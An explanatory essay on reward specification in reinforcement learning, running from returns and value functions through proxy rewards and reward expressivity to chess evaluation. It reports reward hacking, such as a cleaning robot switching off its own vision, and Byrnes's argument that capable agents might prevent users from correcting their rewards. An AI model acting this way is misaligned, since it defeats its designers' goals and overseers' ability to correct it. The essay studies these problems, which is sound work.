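# Specifying reward for AI agents: why people must say what counts as good, and what hand-built rewards cost

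## Reward, value and the designer's goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Researchers have used the method to beat the best human players at Go and to control cooling in data centres, and it is now a routine stage in making language models, the systems behind AI chatbots.

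Somebody has to decide what earns the reward. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls this reward specification, which means giving the agent a reward function, the rule that computes the reward. The method is appealing largely because a designer who can rate solutions does not need to know one in advance, and the agent may find a better one than any person could have shown it. This freedom also causes problems, because training pushes the agent towards whatever the rule scores highly, and the rule, as Roy observes, typically misses part of what its designer values. The agent ends up in situations the designer did not have in mind when writing the rule.

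### The agent's loop

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the standard account in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (second edition, 2018). At each time step, the agent observes its situation and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and the next observation. An observation is called a state if it contains everything from the past that matters for the future. In chess, the state is the position on the board, an action is a legal move, and the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any position before the end. One complete game, or one trip through a maze, is an episode.

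Sutton and Barto treat everything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, including a robot's own motors. The computation of reward is also outside the agent, even when it runs on the same machine, because it defines the task. This boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its reward works and still fail to earn it, just as a person can understand a Rubik's cube without being able to solve it.

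The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is the policy. Formally, a policy gives a probability to every available action in every state; in practice it is usually a neural network, and learning means changing that network. The aim of the changes is a high total over the whole episode, with later rewards usually counted for less. This total is the return, and from step t onwards it is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

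where Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ (gamma), the discount, is a number between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. With γ at 0 only the next reward matters. With γ close to 1, a reward a hundred steps away still carries weight.

Nobody can observe a return until the rewards have arrived, so most learning methods also estimate it in advance. The value of a state is the average return an agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy. A value function assigns a value to every state. In practice, systems use a learned estimate of this function and correct it against the rewards that follow.

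### A corridor of five cells

For example, an agent can step left or right in a corridor of five cells. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. If the agent steps left from cell 1, it hits a wall and stays where it is. The discount factor is 0.9. The table shows the value of each cell under two policies, one that always steps right and one that steps left or right with equal probability.

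| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on entering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value, always stepping right | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Value, tossing a coin | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0 |

The second row is easiest to read from right to left. The next step from cell 4 earns a reward of 1, so cell 4 has value 1. Cell 3 is one step further from that reward, so its value is 0.9. Cell 2 has value 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and cell 1 has value 0.729. Each value equals the reward on the next step plus 0.9 times the value of the next cell. Cell 5 has value 0 because the episode ends on arrival and no more reward follows.

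In the third row, the corridor and the reward are unchanged, but every cell before the end has a lower value because the coin-tossing agent wanders and reaches the reward later. Value therefore depends on both what earns reward and how the agent will behave from then on.

The discount matters here too. If it is 1, the first four cells all have value 1 under both policies, because the coin-tosser eventually reaches the goal and a late reward counts as much as an early one. Sutton and Barto set a version of this as an exercise, in which a designer gives a maze-running robot +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, without a discount, and finds that it never gets any better at escaping. Presumably the designer wanted a fast escape, but the robot earned the same return however long it took. The usual fix is a reward of −1 for every step, which makes the return from cell 1 equal to −4 for the direct route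 and lower for any detour.

### Three ways for a situation to be good

A chess player or a robot's owner will call a situation "good" without saying in what sense. Here the word can mean at least three things: the situation brings reward at once, the expected return from it is high, or it is what the designer wants. The *Introduction* to the same textbook separates the first two senses. A state may always yield little reward and still have high value because richly rewarded states regularly follow it, and the reverse can also happen. Cells 4 and 5 of the corridor are examples of the two cases. The third sense, the designer's goal, is not part of the mathematics of the loop.

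*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the reward function gives 1 for cleaning the attic and nothing for the other two. Adding a battery, a flight of stairs and a discount factor of 0.9 to this example lets us compare reward, value and the owner's goal at three moments in the robot's day.

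| Situation | Reward on reaching it | Value | Worth to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic just cleaned, other rooms dirty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Foot of the attic stairs, battery full, all rooms dirty | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bedroom and kitchen clean, attic dirty, battery flat | 0 | 0 | 2 |

At the foot of the stairs, the robot needs one step to climb and one to clean, so the value there is 0.9. A different row ranks highest in each column. The learning algorithm builds its value estimates from the rewards, but it has no access to the last column, which only the owner knows. Better learning would make the value estimates more accurate but would not make the kitchen any cleaner.

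Researchers who study this gap sometimes write down the last column too. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a room where a box stands between the agent and its destination. The reward covers only reaching the destination. A separate performance function, used to judge the result, subtracts a further 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where the push is irreversible. Such a function rarely exists outside a test environment, because a designer who could write it in full could have used it as the reward.

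Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* sets a demanding standard for matching reward to the designer's goal: expected return should rank outcomes, and gambles between them, in the same order as the people concerned would. His example is a car that earns 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. These rewards rank the three outcomes correctly, but a trip with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. That is higher than the return for staying parked, though hardly anyone would accept the trip. The sizes of the rewards therefore matter as well as their order, and people are not used to stating their wishes that precisely.

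### Sparse, dense and proxy rewards

A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, like the reward in the corridor or the reward for winning at chess. A dense reward gives informative feedback at most steps. For example, to teach a robot to walk, researchers have rewarded it at every step in proportion to its forward movement. Sparse rewards are often easy to write and slow to learn from. Agents usually learn faster from dense rewards, but the designer has to make many more decisions about what to reward, and each one can make the reward differ from the goal.

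A proxy reward stands in for the designer's goal and only partly agrees with it. If the goal is a clean house, payment for cleaning the attic is a proxy reward. Reward hacking means obtaining high reward in a way that defeats the designer's goal. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give the standard example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess might switch off its own vision. They treat a robot that knocks over a vase on its way to a mess as a different fault, a side effect. That robot does its job, but its reward function leaves out the vase.

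Some omissions from a reward are harmless, but the three-room house shows that a small change can make a reward hackable. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its total can never lower the true one. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A reward that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and leaves out only the kitchen is unhackable. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, even though the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 2. Rounding can cause the same failure. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is still unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone (2 against 1), although the owner would rather have the kitchen (3 against 2.5).

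Skalse and colleagues show that if the agent may follow any policy, including ones that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Their definition covers anything that could go wrong among all possible policies, and they call it conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a test closer to practice. It defines reward hacking as occurring when training on the proxy produces a policy that is worse, by the true reward, than a base policy such as typical human driving. A proxy can be hackable under the first definition for years before anyone observes reward hacking under the second, if they ever do.

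### Language models as agents

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text. They have the network predict each token from the ones before it, then adjust the network to make the actual next token more likely. This stage needs no reward function. The resulting model can continue almost any text and has learned a great deal about the world, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

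Further training turns a pretrained language model into something useful. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives a full recipe for this post-training. The model first imitates examples of good answers, then learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better, and finally undergoes reinforcement learning. The terms used for the agent-environment loop fit this last stage with little adjustment. *DéjàQ* (2026) treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. The model is the policy, and writing one answer is an episode.

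The reward can come from a reward model, a second network that developers train to predict how people would score or rank an answer. It can also come from an automatic check. Lambert and colleagues named this kind of reward a verifiable reward. They gave 10 points to an answer that passed and 0 to one that failed, and their training objective subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. For school mathematics problems, a program extracted the final number from the answer and compared it with the known solution. For instructions with a testable constraint, a program checked whether the answer met it. For code, developers can run the model's program against a set of tests.

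On their smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, this last stage raised the score on a test of grade-school mathematics from 84.3% to 87.6%. On the 70-billion-parameter model the score stayed at 93.5%, probably because there was little left to gain. They also found that with a weaker penalty for drift the average over all their tests tended to fall, even though the reward, which checked only the final number, was exact.

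*Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) points out that verifiable rewards are usually sparse because they depend on the final answer. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a version that gives +1 to every token of a correct answer and −1 to every token of an incorrect one. A correct line of algebra therefore gets the same −1 as a later mistake that makes the final answer wrong.

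Even so, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) calls this the de facto method for mathematics and code. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) chose it because every prompt in the training data allowed a clear-cut check, which avoided the need for a reward model whose errors might have swamped the learning signal. The engineering guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends making a task verifiable wherever possible, because a program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, while a reward model is an approximation with errors the policy can exploit.

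Much of what people ask of a language model has no such check. For example, no program decides whether a letter of condolence is tactful. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used a publicly available reward model to judge this kind of open-ended quality, but lowered the scores of answers that ran too long, so the reward model's score evidently didn't quite match what the developers wanted either.

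## Why the standard of success has to come from people

The developers of Rufus-Air could correct their reward model's scores because they already had an opinion on how long a good answer should be. The training process did not give them that opinion. The argument that such standards have to come from people has four premises:

1. An agent that learns to act needs some ranking of outcomes from better to worse.
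2. A reward can express the ranking its designer has in mind.
3. The world does not supply that ranking.
4. Nothing else supplies it either.

If all four claims hold, people have to supply the ranking. Some of the claims are less certain than others, and the last is true only if read narrowly.

### Learning to act needs a ranking

If entering cell 5 of the five-cell corridor earned 0 like every other step, the rewards would not rank any outcome above another. Every policy would have a return of 0, and the learning algorithm would have no basis for changing the agent's behaviour.

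Some kinds of learning don't need a ranking. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton describes how an agent can build a model of the world by acting and watching what follows, and most of that learning does not depend on reward. But prediction alone is not enough to choose an action. An agent that could foresee the result of every chess move would still have no reason to pick one until something marked winning as better than losing.

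A pretrained language model is a partial exception, because it continues a passage roughly as a human writer would, without any ranking of outcomes. People's standards still influence the text through the writers' aims and the developers' choice of training data. Sutton complained in the same interview that such a model has no goal, and therefore no right thing to say. When Patel replied that models trained on mathematics problems have the goal of solving them, Sutton accepted that models can have a goal in that case. Those models had been through reinforcement learning, where someone had decided to reward correct answers.

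### Can a reward express every goal?

According to Sutton's version of the reward hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what has to be true of a goal for this to hold.

They describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is everything the agent observed and did, in order. Because outcomes are often uncertain, the preferences must also cover gambles between histories. They prove that a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest observation and action, can express these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

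| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two outcomes, the designer prefers one or is indifferent | Having no view on whether a broken vase is worse than a late dinner |
| Transitivity | Preferences do not run in a circle | Attic over bedroom, bedroom over kitchen, kitchen over attic |
| Independence | Anyone who prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, if the alternative is the same | Preferring A to B, but switching when a coin toss might replace either with C |
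| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Wanting a car to arrive, but preferring to stay parked over any chance of a crash, however small |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step | Wanting the agent's second turn to differ from its first |

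The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Anyone whose preferences meet them can assign each history a number, its utility, so that a better gamble always has a higher average utility. A reward then exists in a trivial sense, because at every step we can give the agent a reward equal to the change in the utility of the whole history so far. But computing this reward may require remembering everything that has happened.

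The fifth condition removes the need for memory. It guarantees that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where t·h is the history h with step t placed in front of it, u is utility, r(t) is the reward for that step, and γ(t) is a discount that may differ from step to step. This is the formula for the return with the first reward split off. If two histories A and B follow the same first step, r(t) cancels out of the comparison:

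u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

A shared first step can therefore weaken or remove a preference, but cannot reverse it. Bowling and colleagues extend the result to cases where the designer observes more than the agent, such as when a homeowner can see the kitchen while the robot is in the attic.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues identified tasks that no Markov reward function can express. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who learns it only through the reward she writes. In one example, Bob can take the same two actions in each of two states. Alice wants him to take a different action in each state, but she does not mind which action he takes in which state.

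The difficulty is easiest to see if Bob walks through two rooms, one after the other, and turns left or right in each. Alice is happy with left-right or right-left. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for turning left and right in the first room, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards in the second. The four routes have these returns:

| Route | Acceptable to Alice? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Left, right | Yes | L₁ + γR₂ |
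| Right, left | Yes | R₁ + γL₂ |
| Left, left | No | L₁ + γL₂ |
| Right, right | No | R₁ + γR₂ |

Whatever rewards Alice picks, the returns of the two acceptable routes add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable routes cannot both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones. For example, if she gives a reward of 1 for going left in the first room and 1 for going right in the second, with no discount, left-right has a return of 2, right-left has a return of 0, and each unacceptable route has a return of 1.

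Alice can fix this if the state in the second room includes a record of the first turn, because she can then give a reward of 1 for a turn that differs from it. According to Bowling and colleagues, Abel's group later resolved the example in much this way. So the obstacle is what the reward can depend on, and a designer can often change that.

Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all cases some sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies probably don't resemble the tasks people care about, so the results are weak evidence of how often designers would run into the problem in practice.

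They also give an efficient algorithm for small, fully known environments. It either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They tested it on a standard grid world with a flag, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways at each step. Alice's two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent aims in a safe direction and waits for a slip to carry it onwards. The agent quickly learned one of these policies from the constructed reward. With the usual +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour.

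They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. So Alice may need to know where Bob will be working before she can write his reward.

### Several goals, and attitudes to risk

A common objection is that one number cannot hold several goals at once. Bowling and colleagues take the example of a driverless taxi that should be safe, punctual and sparing with energy. A weighted sum of the three will do if the designer can say how much delay a given saving in energy is worth. Limits are harder to express. Suppose an operator wants the best average punctuality, provided that average energy use stays within a budget, and the taxi has these options (the numbers are invented):

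| Option | Punctuality | Energy left in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Slow trip | 1 | 0 |
| Fast trip | 3 | −1 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 1 |

The slow trip beats the fast one, which is over budget. If a coin toss decides whether the taxi makes the trip or stays parked, the fast trip gives an average punctuality of 1.5 and the budget exactly balances. The slow trip gives an average of 0.5, so the fast trip is now better. The coin toss has reversed the operator's preference, which breaks the independence condition.

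Bowling and colleagues conclude that objectives of this kind do not always count as goals in their sense. That will satisfy readers who already accept independence as a requirement of rationality, but an operator with a monthly energy bill may reasonably answer that the company does want a limit on the average. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives these limits more weight and derives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express several kinds of multi-objective and risk-sensitive task.

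Some attitudes to risk are easy to express in a reward. In Knox's car example, the reward is 10 for arriving and −50 for a crash, so a trip is worthwhile if the chance of arriving is above five in six. A designer who would accept a trip only if that chance is at least 99.99% can lower the reward for a crash to −99,990.

A dislike of variation in itself is harder to express as a reward. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses a further 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the coin's result always gives a total of 1. A designer who subtracts more than twice the variance from the mean will prefer the second policy, but the agent cannot learn it from a reward that ignores the coin's result. As with Alice's two rooms, the remedy is to include the earlier event, here the coin's result,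 in the state.

People still have to say what counts as success in all of these cases. If no simple reward expresses a goal, the designer has to specify more, by adding a constraint, a richer state or some other signal. Mathewson (2024) also points out in *The Reward Problem* that a reward can exist without anyone being able to find it. The algorithms that construct one start from a ranking that the designer has already specified.

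### What measurements can supply

When Patel asked what the reward function of a general learning agent would be, Sutton answered that it "is arbitrary". In chess it is winning, for a squirrel it might be getting nuts, and for animals generally it is avoiding pain and acquiring pleasure. The learning method works with any of them.

The rules of chess define checkmate, but an agent can follow them while trying either to deliver it or to suffer it. If a programmer swaps the +1 for winning and the −1 for losing, the same algorithm learns to lose. In Go, people also had to choose the rules for scoring a finished game. Mathewson notes that rule sets give different results in rare cases, and that the developers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, used a set under which a computer can score any finished position.

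Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object to training in which an expert scores an agent's answer before anyone has acted on it, because the agent then cannot discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer "grounded rewards", which are signals from the environment that result from the agent's actions. An agent that wrote a cake recipe would be rewarded if someone ate the cake and reported that it was tasty. A health assistant's reward might combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. They list more than twenty other candidates, including exam results, profit, energy consumption and likes.

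Somebody still has to choose among these measurements and decide whether higher or lower values are better. A carbon dioxide sensor gives the same readings to an agent meant to slow global warming and to one meant to add carbon dioxide to the air in a greenhouse.

Silver and Sutton accept that an AI that optimises a single signal does not look like one that users can steer. Their solution is to let the user guide the choice of signal. A neural network computes the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. It might combine heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one who is learning Spanish. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network over time.

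With this approach, people still choose what counts as good, but they do so by guiding the system that scores actions rather than by scoring the actions themselves. If it works, a small amount of feedback could direct a large amount of learning, and people would be judging results they had experienced, which is easier than predicting them.

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, argues that this proposal would not work for very capable agents. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he reads it as a search for the right weights on, say, 100 measured signals, though he allows that he may have misread it. If every combination leads to dangerous behaviour, a clever way of choosing between them does not help. He calls the space of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". For example, an agent rewarded for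 a user's fitness readings might, if it could, force that user into endless cardio training.

User feedback would fix this in a weak agent, because the developers would change the reward after the user complained. Byrnes grants that such correction works now and will keep working for a while. He expects it to fail once agents can plan well enough to foresee and prevent it. He says that a reward covering only the next hour might reduce the danger, but would also remove the long-term planning that makes the proposal attractive.

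His argument depends mostly on the word "every", which he supports with examples rather than a proof. He is also writing about future agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning, not today's language models, which get most of theirs from human text. Still, Silver and Sutton do not work out a reward that avoids the problems in his examples. They would correct a badly chosen reward with more feedback from the user, and he has given a reason to doubt that this feedback will always be available.

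### Evolution, and the difference between reward and fitness

Evolution produced the clearest examples of rewards that no person wrote. Hunger and pain shape what animals learn, and they exist because they helped earlier animals survive and reproduce.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, built a small computer model of this process. The model distinguishes between the reward an agent learns from and fitness, a score for the agent's whole life. They define the best reward function as the one that produces the highest average fitness over a range of environments, even if that function does not resemble fitness at all.

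In their first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four rooms. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners changed from one life to the next. Eating kept the agent from being hungry for one step, and each such step added 1 to its fitness. Water added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and thirst returned with a probability of 10% at each step after the agent had drunk. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one looked like this:

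| Agent's condition | Added to fitness | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the first two rows mattered most. They differ by 0.04, which acts as a penalty for thirst. Every reward function that outperformed the best fitness-only one had such a penalty, and performance was highest when the penalty was 0.04. Some reward functions made drinking so attractive that the agent did not eat often enough.

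The second experiment put food in two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, or the food escaped. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so nothing the agent did in that time could add to its fitness. The best of more than 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent slightly less when a box was half-open than when it was closed. With this reward, the agent learned to open boxes during the first half of its life, before any food appeared. Agents with a reward based only on fitness had to start learning once the food was there.

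The experiments show why a designer might not want to use the goal itself as the reward. Drawing on earlier work by Jonathan Sorg, Abel and colleagues describe two uses of reward, defining the task and guiding the agent so that the task is easier to learn. In the food-and-water grid, fitness defines the task and the thirst penalty guides the agent.

The search found the breadcrumb rewards without human help, but Singh and colleagues had written the fitness function that judged them. The human choice had moved from the reward to the fitness function. In nature nobody made that choice, so a learner's standard doesn't have to come from people. But natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, and a company that bred its software by the same test would get programs that are good at being copied. To get useful programs, its designers would have to decide what counts as useful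 and select for that.

### Curiosity and self-set goals

Sutton suggested to Patel that an agent's reward should depend partly on how much its understanding of its environment improves. That would make curiosity an end in itself, whereas designers often add a curiosity bonus only to help an agent find some other reward. It would also keep an agent learning where nobody had defined a task.

But a designer has to decide how to measure understanding and how much weight to give it against everything else. An agent rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar chess positions would have little reason to checkmate its opponent, since that ends the game and the supply of new positions. It would do well by this curiosity reward without being the chess player someone wanted, and the reward itself can't determine which standard is right.

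Mathewson lists several other sources of reward that might replace a human designer. Agents could reward one another or write each other's reward functions, and an agent's reward could come from its own internal monologue. An agent could also explore without reward and later work out good policies for a collection of reward functions. This last method postpones the human choice of what the agent should do until after it has explored.

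An agent that sets its own goals needs some way of choosing between them, such as preferring goals that are new or just within reach. If programmers write that rule, they have set the standard for choosing goals. If the agent's goals come from a language model, they reflect what people have written about worthwhile things to do.

An agent can also end up with goals that nobody chose. Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid addictive drugs, even though the brain's reward system would respond strongly to them, because taking them would conflict with what they have learned to value. He notes that this looks admirable to the person, but a programmer who had written the reward function would see an agent departing from it. Such an agent has its own standard, which may not be the designer's.

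Mathewson thinks that rewards come from humans and will probably continue to. He says this is true of every reinforcement learning environment he knows, and he invites corrections. He attributes this largely to history and convenience, and thinks that agents might eventually find reward functions by search, though it could take a long time. Even then, he thinks, people would have to judge whether the resulting behaviour was intelligent or meaningful. He does not prove that no other source is possible, but his answer is enough for the argument here, which concerns agents that people build for their own purposes.

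### Copying human social instincts

Byrnes wants to borrow from evolution more selectively. Most people find it rewarding in itself to be kind and to fit in with others, so he infers that something in the human brain's reward system makes it so. If researchers understood how that works, they might be able to build something similar into an AI. He has been working on the problem and says no one has solved it yet.

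The human decisions would come early, when programmers choose which instincts to copy and how strong to make each one. Byrnes likes the idea of turning down the drive for status, for instance. In the discussion below his essay, he considers going further. People could choose social and moral drives they are happy with, give them to AIs, and then accept as good whatever those AIs come to want after learning and reflection. He compares this to entrusting the future to the next generation.

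Of all the proposals here, this one comes closest to handing over the standard, because people would choose only the starting point. One commenter objected that the comparison fails because later generations have been able to repair their predecessors' mistakes, while a powerful AI might make changes that nobody can undo. Byrnes replied that the approach may be the least bad option. Even this proposal requires people to choose once, and whether they should give up the choice after that is a separate question.

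### Games that do not state their goal

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, is a set of puzzle games that tests whether an AI system can work out what to do without instructions. It is the latest in a series devised by the AI researcher François Chollet. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the agent enters an interactive environment with no stated rules or goal and has to explore. If an agent can succeed there, it might seem that nobody needs to supply a standard.

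Agents can now succeed on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, using a special set-up called a provider adapter, scored 100% in results released on 4 December 2026. In the ARC-AGI-3 competition, the winning entry, which is open source and can run offline, scored 72.56%.

Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that surrounds a model and manages its memory and tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. The same model reached 99.9% with a provider adapter (EconoTimes, 2026). NVIDIA (2026) raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% by building the model into a larger agent system.

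Better memory accounts for at least some of these gains. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history when that history grew too long. The model then completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

These agents discovered goals that nobody had described to them, so a designer does not always have to put the standard into words. But people had still set the standard, because the makers of each game decided what would complete a level. They could have built another game with the same pieces and moves but a different goal, and an agent that had learned only how the pieces move could not tell the two games apart. It would have to see which actions completed a level, or guess from what it knew about games that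 people make. Outside a game, there may be no sign that the task is complete. When a robot finishes cleaning a kitchen, for example, someone has to look at the kitchen and decide whether it is clean enough.

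## Chess, where the reward is easy to write and positions are hard to judge

The rules of chess determine whether a finished game is a win, a draw or a loss, so a designer can write the whole reward on one line. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) considered the game an ideal starting point for machine reasoning, partly because both its moves and its goal are "sharply defined".

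The rules of chess score only finished games. A player in the middle of a game has to decide which of about thirty possible next positions is best, and the reward is usually 0 in all of them.

In principle, every chess position has an exact value. Chess involves no luck or hidden information, so from any position either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. Some games have a shortcut for finding out which outcome applies. Shannon's example is Nim, in which players take turns removing matches from piles. The shortcut is to write the size of each pile in binary, one under another. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches (01, 10 and 11) have two ones in each column, so the player about to move will lose.

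Nobody knows a shortcut like this for chess, and playing out every possibility would take far too long. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly a thousand continuations, and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. Shannon calculated that a machine checking one continuation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A dictionary listing the right move for every position would need about 10⁴³ entries.

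Even the exact answer would be only a win, draw or loss, assuming that neither side ever makes a mistake. A position with an extra queen and one with an extra pawn may both be wins, but people and ordinary programs will win the first far more often. As in the five-cell corridor, the value of a position depends on how the players behave from then on.

### Shannon's formula

Shannon therefore proposed an approximate evaluation function, built from what chess players already believed about good positions:

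score = 200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P − 0.5(D + S + I) + 0.1M + …

Each letter stands for White's number minus Black's, and a positive total favours White. K, Q, R, B, N and P are the kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. The next three terms penalise weak pawns: doubled pawns (D) share a column, backward pawns (S) have fallen behind their neighbours, and isolated pawns (I) have no friendly pawn in either adjacent column. M is mobility, the number of legal moves available. The king's weight of 200 makes checkmate outweigh everything else. Shannon called the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 his rough estimates.

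The program combines this formula with looking ahead. It tries each of its moves, assumes the opponent will choose the reply that scores worst for the program, and picks the move whose worst score is highest. In one of Shannon's examples, White has three moves whose worst scores are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first.

A position with few pieces shows how the scoring works. White has a king on h2 and pawns on a5, b5 and c5. Black has a king on h5 and pawns on a7, b7 and c7. (The letter is the column and the number is the row, counted from White's side.) It is White's turn. Each side has three healthy pawns and eight legal moves, so the score is 0.

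White now pushes the middle pawn to b6, and Black's a-pawn captures it. White pushes the c-pawn to c6, and Black's b-pawn captures that. White then moves the last pawn to a6. Counting Black's two c-pawns as one doubled pawn, and no pawn as backward, the formula gives:

| Term | White | Black | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kings | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pawns | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Doubled pawns | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
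| Isolated pawns | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Legal moves | 6 | 7 | −0.1 |
| **Total** | | | **−2.1** |

White is two pawns down but winning. The pawn on a6 needs two more moves to reach the last row and become a queen, and Black's king is too far away to stop it. The sacrifice also works against Black's other replies. If Black first captures with the c-pawn, White pushes the a-pawn and then gets the white c-pawn through. If Black doesn't capture, White's b-pawn captures one of its neighbours and becomes a queen even sooner.

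Shannon knew that his formula was unreliable during an exchange of pieces, when one side may be a queen ahead for a single move, so he wanted programs to apply it only in quiet positions. This position is quiet, since neither side can capture anything. He also meant the formula for the middle game, and he listed passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop, among the terms still to add. But a bonus large enough to correct the score here would be badly wrong if Black's king stood on d8, because the king could then catch the pawn in time.

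Looking further ahead would also help, if the program could look far enough. Shannon estimated that searching three moves by each side would require about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move at one evaluation per microsecond. Suppose a program that searches this far is playing White just after Black's first capture. Recapturing keeps the pawns level, while pushing to c6 leaves White two pawns down when the search stops, because the new queen appears only on the fourth move. The program therefore recaptures and no longer has a winning position.

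### Deep Blue and the labour of writing judgement down

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, took this approach much further. Its evaluation was still essentially a sum of features, but its chips recognised about 8,000 patterns, and the team could set 8,150 parameters. People created or tuned the large majority of the features and weights by hand.

The rules for rooks show how much work was involved. Shannon had quoted the maxim that rooks belong on open files, meaning columns without pawns. In Deep Blue this became a table of 192 entries for each side. The entry used depended on whether an enemy pawn stood on the file, what blocked the way, whether the side had a pawn of its own there, how many of its rooks were free of its own pawns, and how close the file was to the centre. Another rule gave a rook about half the usual credit if the pawn in front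 of it could capture an enemy pawn. This rule was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

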